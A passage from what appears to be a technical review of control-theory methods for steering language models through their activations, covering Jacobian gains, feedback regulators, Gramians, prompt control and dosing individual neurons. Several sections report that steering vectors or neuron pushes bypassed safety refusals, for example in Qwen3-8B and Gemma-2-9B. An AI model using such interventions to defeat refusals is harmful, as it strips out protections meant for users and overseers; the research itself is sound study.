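Asikis and colleagues say they chose the drivers by maximum matching, but they must have used it differently from Liu, Slotine and Barabási. If the links run both ways, all the nodes of such a grid can be paired, which would give only one driver. The experiment also provides no evidence that maximum matching finds good drivers, since every strategy used nodes from the same driver set. It does show that the inputs matter a lot, because with the same budget, the peak was three times as high with random strengths as with constant measures in the right place.

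The successful interventions aimed for existing attractors, synchrony or a low infection rate, rather than trying to set every node to an arbitrary value. In most cases, the researchers had the full equations. The sea-squirt experiments did not need them because the embryo already had the desired attractors. Small errors were tolerable because either a controller kept measuring and correcting the state, or the state returned to the attractor on its own. Steering a language model usually has a similarly modest target, and the exact equations are available. But a fixed steering vector has no feedback, and nobody has found attractors inside the model that would correct the errors instead.

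### Interactions among more than two nodes

In an ordinary network diagram, each link acts separately, but two nodes sometimes affect a third only in combination. A hypergraph can represent such cases because its links can join more than two nodes. For example, a link from nodes 2 and 3 to node 1 might represent a term such as $x_2x_3$ in the equation for node 1. Pickard, Mao and Chen (2026) extended Lin's theorem to hypergraphs in *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs*. Transformers contain many products like $x_2x_3$. In Llama models, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream.

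Lin's two conditions carry over with some changes. An input can pass through a group link only after it has reached every node at the start of that link. A dilation is now a set with more nodes than distinct incoming group links. The result applies when every term in the equations multiplies an odd number of variables. Terms that multiply an even number can cause the same problem as in Sun and colleagues' counterexample, where a square can push a node in only one direction.

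Maximum matching finds the dilations but not the nodes that inputs can't reach, so it often gives too few drivers. Pickard and colleagues therefore start with the matching and add drivers one at a time until every node is reachable. They compared this method with an exhaustive search on small random hypergraphs. With 20 nodes and 20 links of six nodes each, matching alone gave an average of 2.8 drivers, but the true minimum averaged 8.8. Their method gave 11.8, which is enough for control but about a third more than necessary.

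The method is fast enough for hypergraphs with 20,000 nodes. All the tests used artificial networks and counted drivers without simulating any inputs. In the networks with large hubs, the drivers again tended to be nodes with fewer incoming links than average.

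## Computing interventions across the layers of a language model

Anyone with a language model's files can calculate how a small change in one internal value affects any later value. Researchers can therefore apply the formulas for gain and control energy to a real model, as long as the changes are small.

### Linearising a model around one prompt

The usual method treats depth as time and follows only the last token. An experimenter runs the model on a prompt and records that token's residual stream before each layer. If they then add a small change $\delta x_\ell$ before layer $\ell$, the change after that layer is roughly

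$$\delta x_{\ell+1} \approx A_\ell\, \delta x_\ell.$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ is the layer's Jacobian, and it takes the place of $A$ in the linear theory. To follow a change through several layers, the experimenter multiplies their Jacobians together.

The calculation changes only the last token and holds all the others fixed. This introduces no error in a model that reads from left to right, because nothing computed at the earlier tokens depends on the last one.

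The Jacobian depends on the prompt. Suppose a layer turns a number $x$ into $x + 0.1x^2$. Near $x = 1$ it multiplies small changes by 1.2, and near $x = 5$ it multiplies them by 2. A linear model fitted to one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

### Predicting the gain at each layer

*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, by Nettasinghe and Joseph, tested this approach on three sizes of GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. They used ten two-way classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. For each task, they took the difference between the two classes' average activations as the steering direction $v_k$ at each layer $k$. The score was the position of the final residual stream along the last of these directions, $v_L$. Adding $u_k v_k$ before layer $k$ should change this score by $g_k u_k$, where the gain is

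$$g_k = v_L^{\top} A_{L-1} \cdots A_{k+1} A_k\, v_k.$$

In GPT-2-large, each Jacobian is a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix. Nettasinghe and Joseph reduced this to 32 by 32 by keeping only 32 directions at each layer. One is the steering direction, and they found the other 31 by following earlier pushes through the average Jacobians to see which directions the pushes ended up in. Random directions gave worse predictions.

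They then measured the real gains on new prompts by adding and subtracting a small multiple of $v_k$ at each layer in turn:

| Model | Parameters | Mean rank correlation, predicted and measured gains | Mean ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 0.995 | 0.997 |

In GPT-2-large, the predictions matched the whole curve of gain against depth. The gain rose steadily towards the last layer on some tasks and was about equally high across many middle and late layers on others, so no single layer is best for every task.

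The claim that larger models are easier to linearise is less secure. It rests on three models from one family, and nearly all the improvement comes between the two largest. Some tasks were already highly predictable in the smaller models. Rank correlation is an easy test when the gain rises steadily across layers, since guessing that later layers have more gain would score perfectly. GPT-2-large is also only about a tenth the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

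### Spreading a dose over the layers

Once the gains are known, the cheapest way to change the score by $s$ is to push at every layer in proportion to its gain:

$$u = \frac{s}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g.$$

Suppose a model has three layers with gains of 1, 2 and 3, and the aim is to raise the score by 1. Then $\lVert g\rVert^2 = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14$.

| Schedule | Inputs at the three layers | Energy |
|---|---|---|
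| Least energy | 1/14, 2/14, 3/14 | 0.071 |
| Same input everywhere | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.083 |
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 1/3 | 0.111 |
| First layer only | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph computed such schedules for GPT-2-large and then searched for the smallest dose that reached the target in the real model. The computed schedule always needed the least energy or tied for the least. Uniform injection often needed two to five times as much, and last-layer injection often needed about ten times as much. Injection at early layers or at a randomly chosen single layer could be far worse.

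Much of the advantage over single layers comes from spreading the dose over GPT-2-large's 36 layers, so uniform injection is the more informative comparison. In the linear model, uniform injection takes more control energy than the best schedule by a factor of 1 plus the squared ratio of the gains' standard deviation to their mean. A factor of two to five means the gains vary widely between layers, so knowing them is useful.

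One backward pass, the calculation used in training, is enough to find the gains without the 32-dimensional model. It gives the derivative of the score with respect to every layer's state, and multiplying each derivative by $v_k$ gives the gain. The small model is more interesting as evidence that a few directions account for most of the effect.

The method's main limitation for choosing small control sets is that it takes the direction as given. It computes how hard to push at each layer, and each push can change all 1,280 entries of the residual stream. Someone could put neurons' write directions into the same formula and rank the neurons by gain, but gradients often fail to find the neurons that control a behaviour, and Nettasinghe and Joseph didn't try this ranking. They also aimed for small changes in an internal score and didn't report whether the generated text changed.

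The given direction may also be poor. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates the favourable case, in which the activations for the two classes form separate clusters and the difference between their averages closely matches the difference within each pair of examples. If the clusters overlap, even a perfect schedule may push the wrong way on many prompts.

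*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests a way to choose layers without computing Jacobians. The method applies the model's output step directly to an intermediate layer and checks whether the right answer is already readable there. In the main results, accuracy was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering at a layer may not change the answer even if the answer is readable there, so the study compared this accuracy with the measured effect of steering at each layer.

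### Computing the direction as well

The Jacobian can also supply the direction. Let $J$ be the Jacobian from some layer to the last one, and let $u_t$ be the vector that the model uses to score word $t$ at the output. To first order, the direction that raises this word's score fastest is

$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t.$$

The Jacobian lens uses this idea, averaging $J$ over many texts so that one matrix can serve every prompt. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses the same vectors to predict side effects. To first order, a push towards one word changes any other word's score in proportion to the dot product of the two words' vectors.

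Murphy and Brostow also found that these directions transfer between models. They fitted a rotation on some of the words, then used it to map the directions for other words from one language model to another. The rotated directions produced 92% of the steering effect achieved with the best unrestricted linear map.

Both methods need a target, such as a word or a class. Power iteration instead looks for the directions to which a network is most sensitive. Let $J$ now be the Jacobian between any two layers. The aim is to find the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes $Jv$ as long as possible:

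1. Start with a random vector $v$.
2. Compute $J^{\top}Jv$.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new $v$.
4. Repeat until $v$ stops changing.

If $J$ triples one direction and leaves another unchanged, a vector that starts as an equal mix of the two contains them in a ratio of 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two. In a model with a residual stream 4,096 wide, $J$ has about 16.8 million entries, but a computer can find each product from a few passes through the model without writing out the matrix. To find more directions, the experimenter runs several vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular to each other.

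The strongest direction is usually easy to separate from the rest, but the weaker ones are not. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle to the last block of four language models and fitted power laws to their singular values, which measure how much $J$ stretches each direction. Under a power law, neighbouring singular values get closer together further down the list, so power iteration takes longer to separate their directions.

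In control terms, the strongest direction is the one that produces the largest change at the later layer for a given energy, but it may be unrelated to the behaviour someone wants to change. Experimenters therefore have to test each vector to find out what it does. They have to test it in both directions, because power iteration doesn't determine the sign. Some vectors found this way have made Qwen3-8B comply with a request it normally refuses, while others only changed the formatting.

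Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses a different matrix, which reproduces the model's output exactly for one input. Golden computes it by treating some factors as constants. For example, holding one factor of $y = x^2$ at 3 gives $y = 3x$, which has the right value at $x = 3$ but a slope of 3 instead of 6. The matrix can therefore match the output exactly and still mispredict the effect of a change. Golden used the matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" to modify activations on unrelated phrases, which made the model mention the bridge even where it didn't fit.

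### What happens at large doses

According to *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the dose. Doubling the dose roughly doubles the intended effect and quadruples the error. The error was negligible in the paper's tests, which used doses up to 3 times the steering vector.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain what happens beyond this range. If an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$, the final residual stream is

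$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha),$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is everything that the later layers add. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so $R(\alpha)$ can't grow beyond a fixed limit. With a large enough dose, $\alpha v$ swamps the other two terms. The model rescales the final vector too, so the next-token probabilities then depend almost entirely on $v$ and hardly at all on the prompt. This is probably one reason why oversteered models repeat themselves. The linear model predicts that the score will keep rising, while in the real model it levels off and the text falls apart.

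### Steering with feedback

A schedule computed in advance can't correct its own errors. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) adds feedback with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from 1960. The regulator computes inputs that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared inputs.

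The trade-off is easiest to see with one layer and one number. Suppose the state is off target by $e$, the layer passes this error on unchanged, and the controller adds $u$. If the cost is $(e+u)^2 + r u^2$, the best input is

$$u = -\frac{e}{1+r}.$$

The controller corrects half the error when $r = 1$ and 80% when $r = 0.25$. For many layers, the regulator works backwards from the last layer, so that each intervention accounts for how later layers will change it.

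Skifstad and colleagues measure how strongly a feature is present at layer $k$ by $v_k^{\top}z_k$, where $z_k$ is the last token's residual stream and $v_k$ is again a difference between average activations. If $\beta_k^*$ is the desired strength, the input is

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^{\top}z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

The matrix $K_k$ comes from the Jacobians and the cost weights, so the direction of the push is fixed in advance and the running model determines its size. If the feature is already at the desired strength, the push is zero.

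Recomputing the Jacobians for every new token would be slow, so the method computes them once and reuses them. This works only if a layer has similar Jacobians on different prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity of their strongest directions, scored from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 in early and late layers. In the middle layers it was only around 0.5, even for prompts about the same topic. Feedback can compensate for some of this mismatch because it reacts to the actual activation.

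The method comes with a bound on the error. If $\delta z_k$ is the deviation from a reference path through the layers, then

$$\lVert\delta z_k\rVert \le \lVert\hat\Phi_{k,1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta z_1\rVert + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\rVert\left(\lVert\varepsilon_i\rVert + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\lVert\delta z_i\rVert^2\right).$$

The matrices $\hat\Phi$ describe how errors propagate through the controlled layers. The term $\varepsilon_i$ arises because the reference path is an average over prompts, which the model wouldn't follow exactly on its own. $L_i$ measures how sharply the layer curves. The bound shrinks with depth only if the controller removes errors faster than curvature adds them.

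This covers the activations and the feature's strength in a single pass, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will be harmless or true. Skifstad and colleagues also estimated $L_i$ from samples, which can miss the worst case. The bound held in all ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B.

They compared the regulator with published steering methods and with a simpler feedback rule of their own. The truthfulness score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones:

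| Model | Toxic outputs: unsteered | Best other method | Regulator | Truthfulness score: unsteered | Best other method | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.50% | 0.18% | 48.6 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.56% | 0.12% | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 53.2 | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

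The regulator did best in every row, although some leads are within the margin of error. Using it to steer for truthfulness also lowered the two Qwen models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about seven points. Unlike Yang and colleagues' comparison, this one didn't include a written prompt as a baseline.

A test on harmful requests shows that a score can change without producing the intended behaviour. Without steering, Gemma-2-9B refused every request. When the regulator acted on the last token, the model refused none, but it gave a harmful answer only 14% of the time and mostly avoided the other requests without openly refusing. When the regulator acted on every token, the model gave a harmful answer 77% of the time.

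The regulator can change every entry of the residual stream at every layer, so it does not control the model through a small set of neurons. In principle, the same calculation could work with inputs restricted to a few neurons' write directions. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies feedback to selected neurons in models that control robots. Earlier work held such neurons at a constant value, which often made the robot fail its task. The newer method measures a quantity such as height at each moment and adjusts each neuron separately according to how far that quantity still is from its target.

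Language models would need a comparable measurement of the text as it develops. Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four time axes in a generative model: tokens, depth, generation and interaction with the world. The regulator plans only along depth. Skifstad and colleagues reapply it for each new token, but its plan doesn't account for how the chosen words will affect later ones.

### Ranking neurons with Gramians

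Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, uses Gramians to rank neurons directly. For one input, the method computes two Jacobians. $B$ describes how the network's input affects each neuron, and $C$ describes how each neuron directly affects the output. They give a controllability and an observability Gramian:

$$W_C = BB^{\top}, \qquad W_O = C^{\top}C.$$

The square roots of the eigenvalues of $W_C W_O$ are the Hankel singular values. A large value corresponds to a pattern of neuron activity that the input easily excites and that strongly affects the output. Moon scores each neuron by its share in these patterns, giving more weight to patterns with larger values.

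The networks in the demonstration have only four and six hidden neurons. In the smaller one, which has one input and one output, the ranking is a poor guide to where to intervene. The last column below is a new calculation from Moon's weights and gives the effect of a small push at each neuron, including effects that pass through the second layer:

| Neuron | Moon's importance score | Change in output per unit of push |
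|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 1 | 0.191 | 0.27 |
| Layer 1, neuron 2 | 0.020 | −0.37 |
| Layer 2, neuron 1 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Layer 2, neuron 2 | 0.002 | −0.44 |

The top-ranked neuron has the weakest effect, and the bottom-ranked one has the second strongest. With a single input, $W_C W_O$ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is proportional to $B$. The ranking therefore depends only on how strongly the input moves each neuron. This ranking can be useful for understanding or pruning a network, as Moon intended, but someone who sets a neuron directly doesn't need the input to move it.

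The ranking also changes with the input. In the six-neuron network, moving to an input where many neurons were nearly inactive cut the largest Hankel singular value from 0.198 to 0.060 and changed which neurons dominated. Moon suggests using approximations to extend the method to language models. The full Gramian for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would have about 210 billion entries.

Gramians fit more naturally in state-space models. These language models keep a running summary of the text and update it by a linear rule whose coefficients depend on the current token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies Gramians to one such model, Mamba. It scores the tokens in a prompt, not the model's neurons, by how strongly each token changes the summary, how long the change lasts and how much it affects the output.

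### Control through prompts

Prompts are the most common way to control a language model, and early results made them look very powerful. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front that would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They tested Llama-7b, Falcon-7b and Falcon-40b:

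| Target token | Share reached with at most ten added tokens |
|---|---|
| The real next token in the passage | At least 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer could make one of the least likely next tokens the most likely one. This may be possible more often than the searches found, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists.

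Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on which outputs added tokens can produce in a single attention layer. The layer's output is a weighted average over the fixed text and the added tokens, so the added tokens must cancel any part of the fixed text's contribution that points away from the target. If that part is larger than $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the weights, the fixed text and the size of the token vectors, no choice of $k$ added tokens can produce the target. The proof doesn't extend to a whole transformer.

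These experiments covered one output token at a time and allowed the added text to be gibberish. Cheng and colleagues tested whether ordinary requests give reliable control over longer outputs. They asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story at a given formality on a scale from 0 to 1, then told each model whether its answer was too formal or too informal, for up to five turns. Without examples in the request, none of the models could produce the full range of formality from nearly every starting prompt. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B covered only 57% of the range. After feedback, the models often overshot the requested formality.

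Larger models did better, but without examples, even Qwen3-14B missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a value at random. Results on one task didn't carry over to others. Gemma3-4B was nearly perfect at producing strings of a requested length but poor at matching a requested formality.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that suitable prompts exist for the formality values they requested, so the failures show that the model doesn't reliably follow a plain request even when it can produce the output. Their statistical guarantee holds only for the chosen kinds of request, starting prompts and scoring method. For the formality task, the guarantee required 204 requests from each of 61 starting prompts, or 12,444 conversations. The same procedure could test a steering vector or a set of neurons, with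 the strength of the intervention as the input.

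## Choosing and dosing a few neurons

The 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B can form about $10^{50}$ different sets of ten. Even at a billion sets per second, testing them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. Testing neurons one at a time is possible, but with 12 prompts and five doses it takes about 27.5 million runs, and it misses neurons that only have an effect together. Finding a small control set therefore requires shortlisting neurons with less compute, then working out how strongly to adjust each one.

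### Making a shortlist

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation contrast | How differently a neuron activates on two kinds of prompt | Two forward passes per prompt pair, covering every neuron | A neuron can respond to something without affecting the output |
| Gradient attribution | The effect of a very small change at each neuron | One forward and one backward pass per prompt, covering every neuron | Misses effects that appear only at large doses |
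| Direct perturbation | The actual effect of one dose | One run per neuron, prompt and dose | Too slow for more than a shortlist |
| Learned sparse features | Directions that often match a recognisable concept | Training a second model, plus one of the rankings above | A feature that detects a concept may not produce it |

Activation contrast is the simplest method. Someone looking for politeness neurons would run the model on polite and rude versions of the same text and rank neurons by the difference in activation. Liu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, used two forward passes per prompt to screen neurons this way and about 150 more to test the candidates.

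Ranking values by raw difference favours late layers, where activations tend to be larger. Feng and colleagues avoid this by counting how often a value is higher on the good example of each pair, and ignoring by how much. On Gemma-2-9B, steering the values chosen this way gave an average accuracy of 83.96% over five reasoning and maths tasks. Ranking by average difference gave 83.12%, choosing values at random gave 79.08%, and the unsteered model scored 78.21%. Choosing values by contrast mattered much more here than how the contrast was measured.

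In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Guo, Li and Chen compared gradients with activation-based scores on sparse features from four models. For small pushes, the gradient matched the measured effect almost exactly. When they removed one feature at a time, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear fit between activation and output. Some of this gap arose because the linear fit used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features that activate earlier, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong.

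In their example, Gemma-2-9B completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results. They chose this example to illustrate the difference, but the wider results agree. With a push as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient identified the strongest feature in 16 of 28 comparisons, while two activation-based rankings did so in 3 and 1. With a push five times as large, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features.

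Sparse features have the same problem as neurons. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that features that respond strongly to a concept in the input rarely produce it in the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

### How hard to push one neuron

The most detailed study of dose is *Leverage Is Not Reach*, by Hongliang Liu of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks (not the Liu who co-authored the matching method). As before, a dose $t$ adds $t$ times the neuron's write direction $v$ to the residual stream $r$. Later layers rescale the stream, so they respond mainly to its direction, and Liu therefore tracks the angle $\theta$ between the new stream and $v$. If $\cos\theta$ is near 0, the neuron has hardly turned the stream, while a value near 1 means the push outweighs everything else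 in the stream.

Liu measures doses in units of a budget, the dose at which the push is as long as the stream itself:

$$B = \frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad g = \frac{t}{B}.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The stream and the push are therefore the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side:

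$$\cos\theta = \frac{t\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert r\rVert^2 + t^2\lVert v\rVert^2}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}.$$

A dose of one budget turns the stream by 45 degrees. Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. The match confirms that the directions are nearly perpendicular, but it isn't evidence about behaviour.

Two values of the cosine matter for control. The trigger is where the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is where the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical. If the trigger is below the ceiling, doses between the two control the model without breaking it.

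Suppose the trigger is 0.3. Solving the formula for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{1-0.3^2}} \approx 0.31,$$

so control starts at about $0.31B$. If the text collapses at $1.5B$, the ceiling is $1.5/\sqrt{1+1.5^2} \approx 0.83$ and the window is wide open. If it collapses at $0.31B$, the ceiling is 0.296 and the window is closed. A gap of 0.004 is far too small to rely on for a real neuron, but many behaviours have higher triggers, and for them the same ceiling leaves no doubt.

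Measuring doses this way avoids the common mistake of rejecting a usable neuron because it was tested at the wrong dose. Suppose one neuron has a budget of 20 and another has a budget of 100, and both have a trigger of 0.3 budgets and collapse at 1.5 budgets. A fixed dose of 30 breaks the model through the first neuron and is slightly too weak at the second. An experimenter would probably reject both, although a dose of 10 at the first or 50 at the second would have worked. Liu found one neuron that looked merely destructive at a fixed dose but had a usable window.

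Liu also measured the collapse point for 24 random neurons in each of the six models. The average was between 1.37 and 1.65 budgets in the five Qwen and Llama models but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. Nearly all the length of Gemma's residual stream lies along one dimension, so a push that is short compared with the whole stream can still be much larger than the part of the stream in the other dimensions.

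Gemma neurons have a second limit, because the model rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream. For the four neurons Liu tested, the cosine never rose above 0.19, however high the activation. In most models, setting a neuron's activation has the same effect as adding its write direction to the stream, but in Gemma it does not.

### Neurons that switch language and arithmetic

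Inside the window, two of Liu's neurons can override the prompt. One switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese on all 12 English prompts, and it still worked when the prompt told the model to use only English. The other makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply, so the model completes "3 + 4 =" as "3 × 4 = 12", even when the prompt begins with worked examples of addition.

| | Language neuron | Arithmetic neuron |
|---|---|---|
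| Trigger (cosine) | 0.32 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Ceiling (cosine) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| First sign of the change inside the window | First token | Eighth token |
| Answers that kept the change after the push stopped | 83–100% | 8–33% |

Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer as each of these two, with matched budgets. In every case the model still added correctly or wrote fluent English, so pushing a neuron hard isn't enough on its own to cause either effect.

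How quickly a neuron triggers a switch in the model's output depends on the dose. The language neuron switched the model to Chinese immediately at a cosine of 0.28 but took 96 tokens at 0.20, so an experimenter who read only the first sentence would have missed the switch at the lower dose. The arithmetic switch did not appear before the eighth token at any dose, so a method that examines only the next token can't detect it.

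The last row of the table bears on the earlier question of whether steering can move a language model into a behaviour that then sustains itself. The model usually kept writing in Chinese after the push ended. It also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when Liu started the answer in Chinese and applied no push. The text already written therefore keeps the behaviour going, and no lasting internal state is needed to explain it.

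Some behaviours may have no such neuron. Liu looked for one that makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, but scanned 1,200 neurons and found none. A faster test of 57,344 neurons found many that made the model start its answer with a brace, but even the best produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. A search for a neuron that reverses a sorted list also failed. Two of the four attempts therefore succeeded, although neither failed search covered the whole model.

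### How well the predictions held up

The main test used 15 neurons, all linked to safety-related behaviours, from five models. Before pushing any of them, Liu predicted the ceiling for 14 and gave a verdict for all 15 on whether the window was open. The average error in the ceiling was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. Eleven of the 15 verdicts were correct, compared with ten if Liu had guessed "open" every time.

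This is very little evidence that the verdicts are useful. Getting 11 of 15 neurons right is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 89%. Guessing "open" for every neuron outside Gemma would have been right for 12, although that rule relies on Liu's earlier finding that Gemma collapses easily.

The ceiling predictions are better than the verdicts, but on average they are no more accurate than two fixed guesses. In a new calculation from Liu's published values, guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron gives the same average error as the predictions, 0.14. Adjusting for each neuron's depth therefore did not reduce the average error here. The budget is still useful for converting a ceiling into a dose.

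The central claim, that control is possible exactly when the trigger is below the ceiling, is also close to a definition, as Liu acknowledges. It becomes a real prediction only if both values are known beforehand, and Liu can't calculate the trigger from the weights. The test instead used rough estimates based on the type of behaviour. If a neuron had no effect at any safe dose, Liu recorded it as having no reachable trigger and didn't count it against the theory. Two of the four wrong verdicts were of this kind.

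Liu is the only author and works for a company with a commercial interest in AI security. That isn't a reason to reject the results, but because they involve so few neurons, someone else needs to repeat them. The language and arithmetic neurons are in public models, so repeating the results should be easy.

### Strong neurons with weak gradients

Liu used gradients and, separately, activation contrast plus a filter to shortlist neurons that might control one safety-related behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B. The top 19 neurons from the contrast method included all four already known to control the behaviour, while the top 20 from gradients included none. However, this test is unfair because Liu seems to have originally found those four by contrast. The measured effects are better evidence, since pushing the contrast neurons changed the behaviour in 54 of 456 neuron-prompt combinations, compared with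 18 of 480 for the gradient neurons.

A gradient can miss a strong control point because it measures the effect of a very small push. Suppose a behaviour switches when some score reaches zero, and two neurons change the score like this:

$$\text{first neuron: } -1 + 4g^2, \qquad \text{second neuron: } -1 + 0.5g.$$

The first neuron switches the behaviour at half a budget, while the second would need two budgets, by which point the text has collapsed. Yet any ranking by gradient puts the second neuron higher, because the first has a gradient of exactly zero. At a hundredth of a budget, the first raises the score by 0.0004 and the second by 0.005.

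Liu's arithmetic neuron behaves somewhat like the first. It ranked last by gradient in a pool of 61 neurons but first by curvature, which corresponds to the $g^2$ term. Liu's explanation is that the neuron's push points away from the directions that directly affect the next token, and later layers turn that push into a change of behaviour. Curvature doesn't work as a search method either. In a scan of 200 neurons in two Qwen models, several had higher curvature than the arithmetic neuron, but none of them switched the operation.

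Neurons with long write directions tend to have large gradients, but they also have small budgets, so the same dose brings them closer to collapse. Measuring the gradient per budget instead of per unit of dose would correct for this, though it would still miss a neuron whose gradient is zero.

This matters for most of the methods in the last few sections, because Jacobian gains, Gramians and control energy all come from first derivatives. The arithmetic neuron would rank at or near the bottom by squared gain, so choosing the ten control points with the largest squared gains would leave it out. The result from Guo and colleagues is consistent with this, since gradients predicted the effects of small pushes and removals well but failed at large doses. Control starts at about $0.31B$ for Liu's two neurons, which is nearly a third of the length of the whole residual stream and so not a small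 push. Gradients are therefore a sensible choice for gentle adjustments, but they can completely miss neurons that act as switches.

### Super weights

A few individual weights matter so much that removing them ruins the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set these "super weights" to zero in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Four other models collapsed in the same way.

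Super weights are hard to recognise by size. In five further models, Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights and measured no effect. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) also notes that super weights aren't necessarily the largest and that they produce very large activations that persist from layer to layer. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions caused the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

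That consistency explains why removing a super weight breaks a model without selecting a behaviour. According to Liu, a super weight accounts for 95–99% of the length of the residual stream at the first token, whatever the text. Every later layer was trained with this large value present, so removing it gives them all unfamiliar input on every prompt. The output therefore degrades in general rather than shifting towards Chinese or multiplication. Liu also describes super weights as setting the budget $B$. This is less convincing, because Liu measures $B$ at the tokens the model generates, where a super weight accounts for only 3–12% of the length.

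The parts of a network whose removal does the most damage can also be bad places to make changes. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B to answer science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.18%.

The effect of removing a single activation channel differs between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes one such channel in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Without this channel, the model repeats itself on every prompt. Removing the largest channel of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly lowers its accuracy on maths problems.

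### Sets of several neurons

Liu found that pushing several controlling neurons at equally large doses made the text collapse. This happens because the combined push is larger than each push alone. Two perpendicular pushes of 1.2 budgets each have a combined length of about 1.7 budgets, so a model that collapses at 1.5 can tolerate either push but not both. If ten perpendicular neurons in one layer share a limit of 1.5 budgets equally, each gets 0.47 and reaches a cosine of only 0.26, so ten neurons that each need to reach a trigger of 0.3 can't all work at once. A set of ten can still work if the neurons push towards the same change, because none then has to reach a trigger alone. Doses also need to differ between neurons. Searching for a separate dose for each of two neurons raised Liu's success rate from 83% with one neuron to 100% with both.

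Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, choose the neurons and their doses together. Their "neurons" are single values in the output of attention heads, not feed-forward neurons. The method has four steps:

1. Record how each value differs, on average, between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none.
2. Multiply this difference by a gradient, adjusted to make it less erratic, to estimate how much the change would help.
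3. Select the values with the largest estimates.
4. Apply the change, recalculate, and adjust both the selection and the doses, for up to 50 rounds.

They tested this on 12 tasks with three models. Six tasks ask for something in the prompt, such as the one fruit in a list of words. The other six ask for something new, such as a country's capital. The model gets no examples or instructions, so it has to learn from the intervention alone what the task is. The table gives the average accuracy for two of the models:

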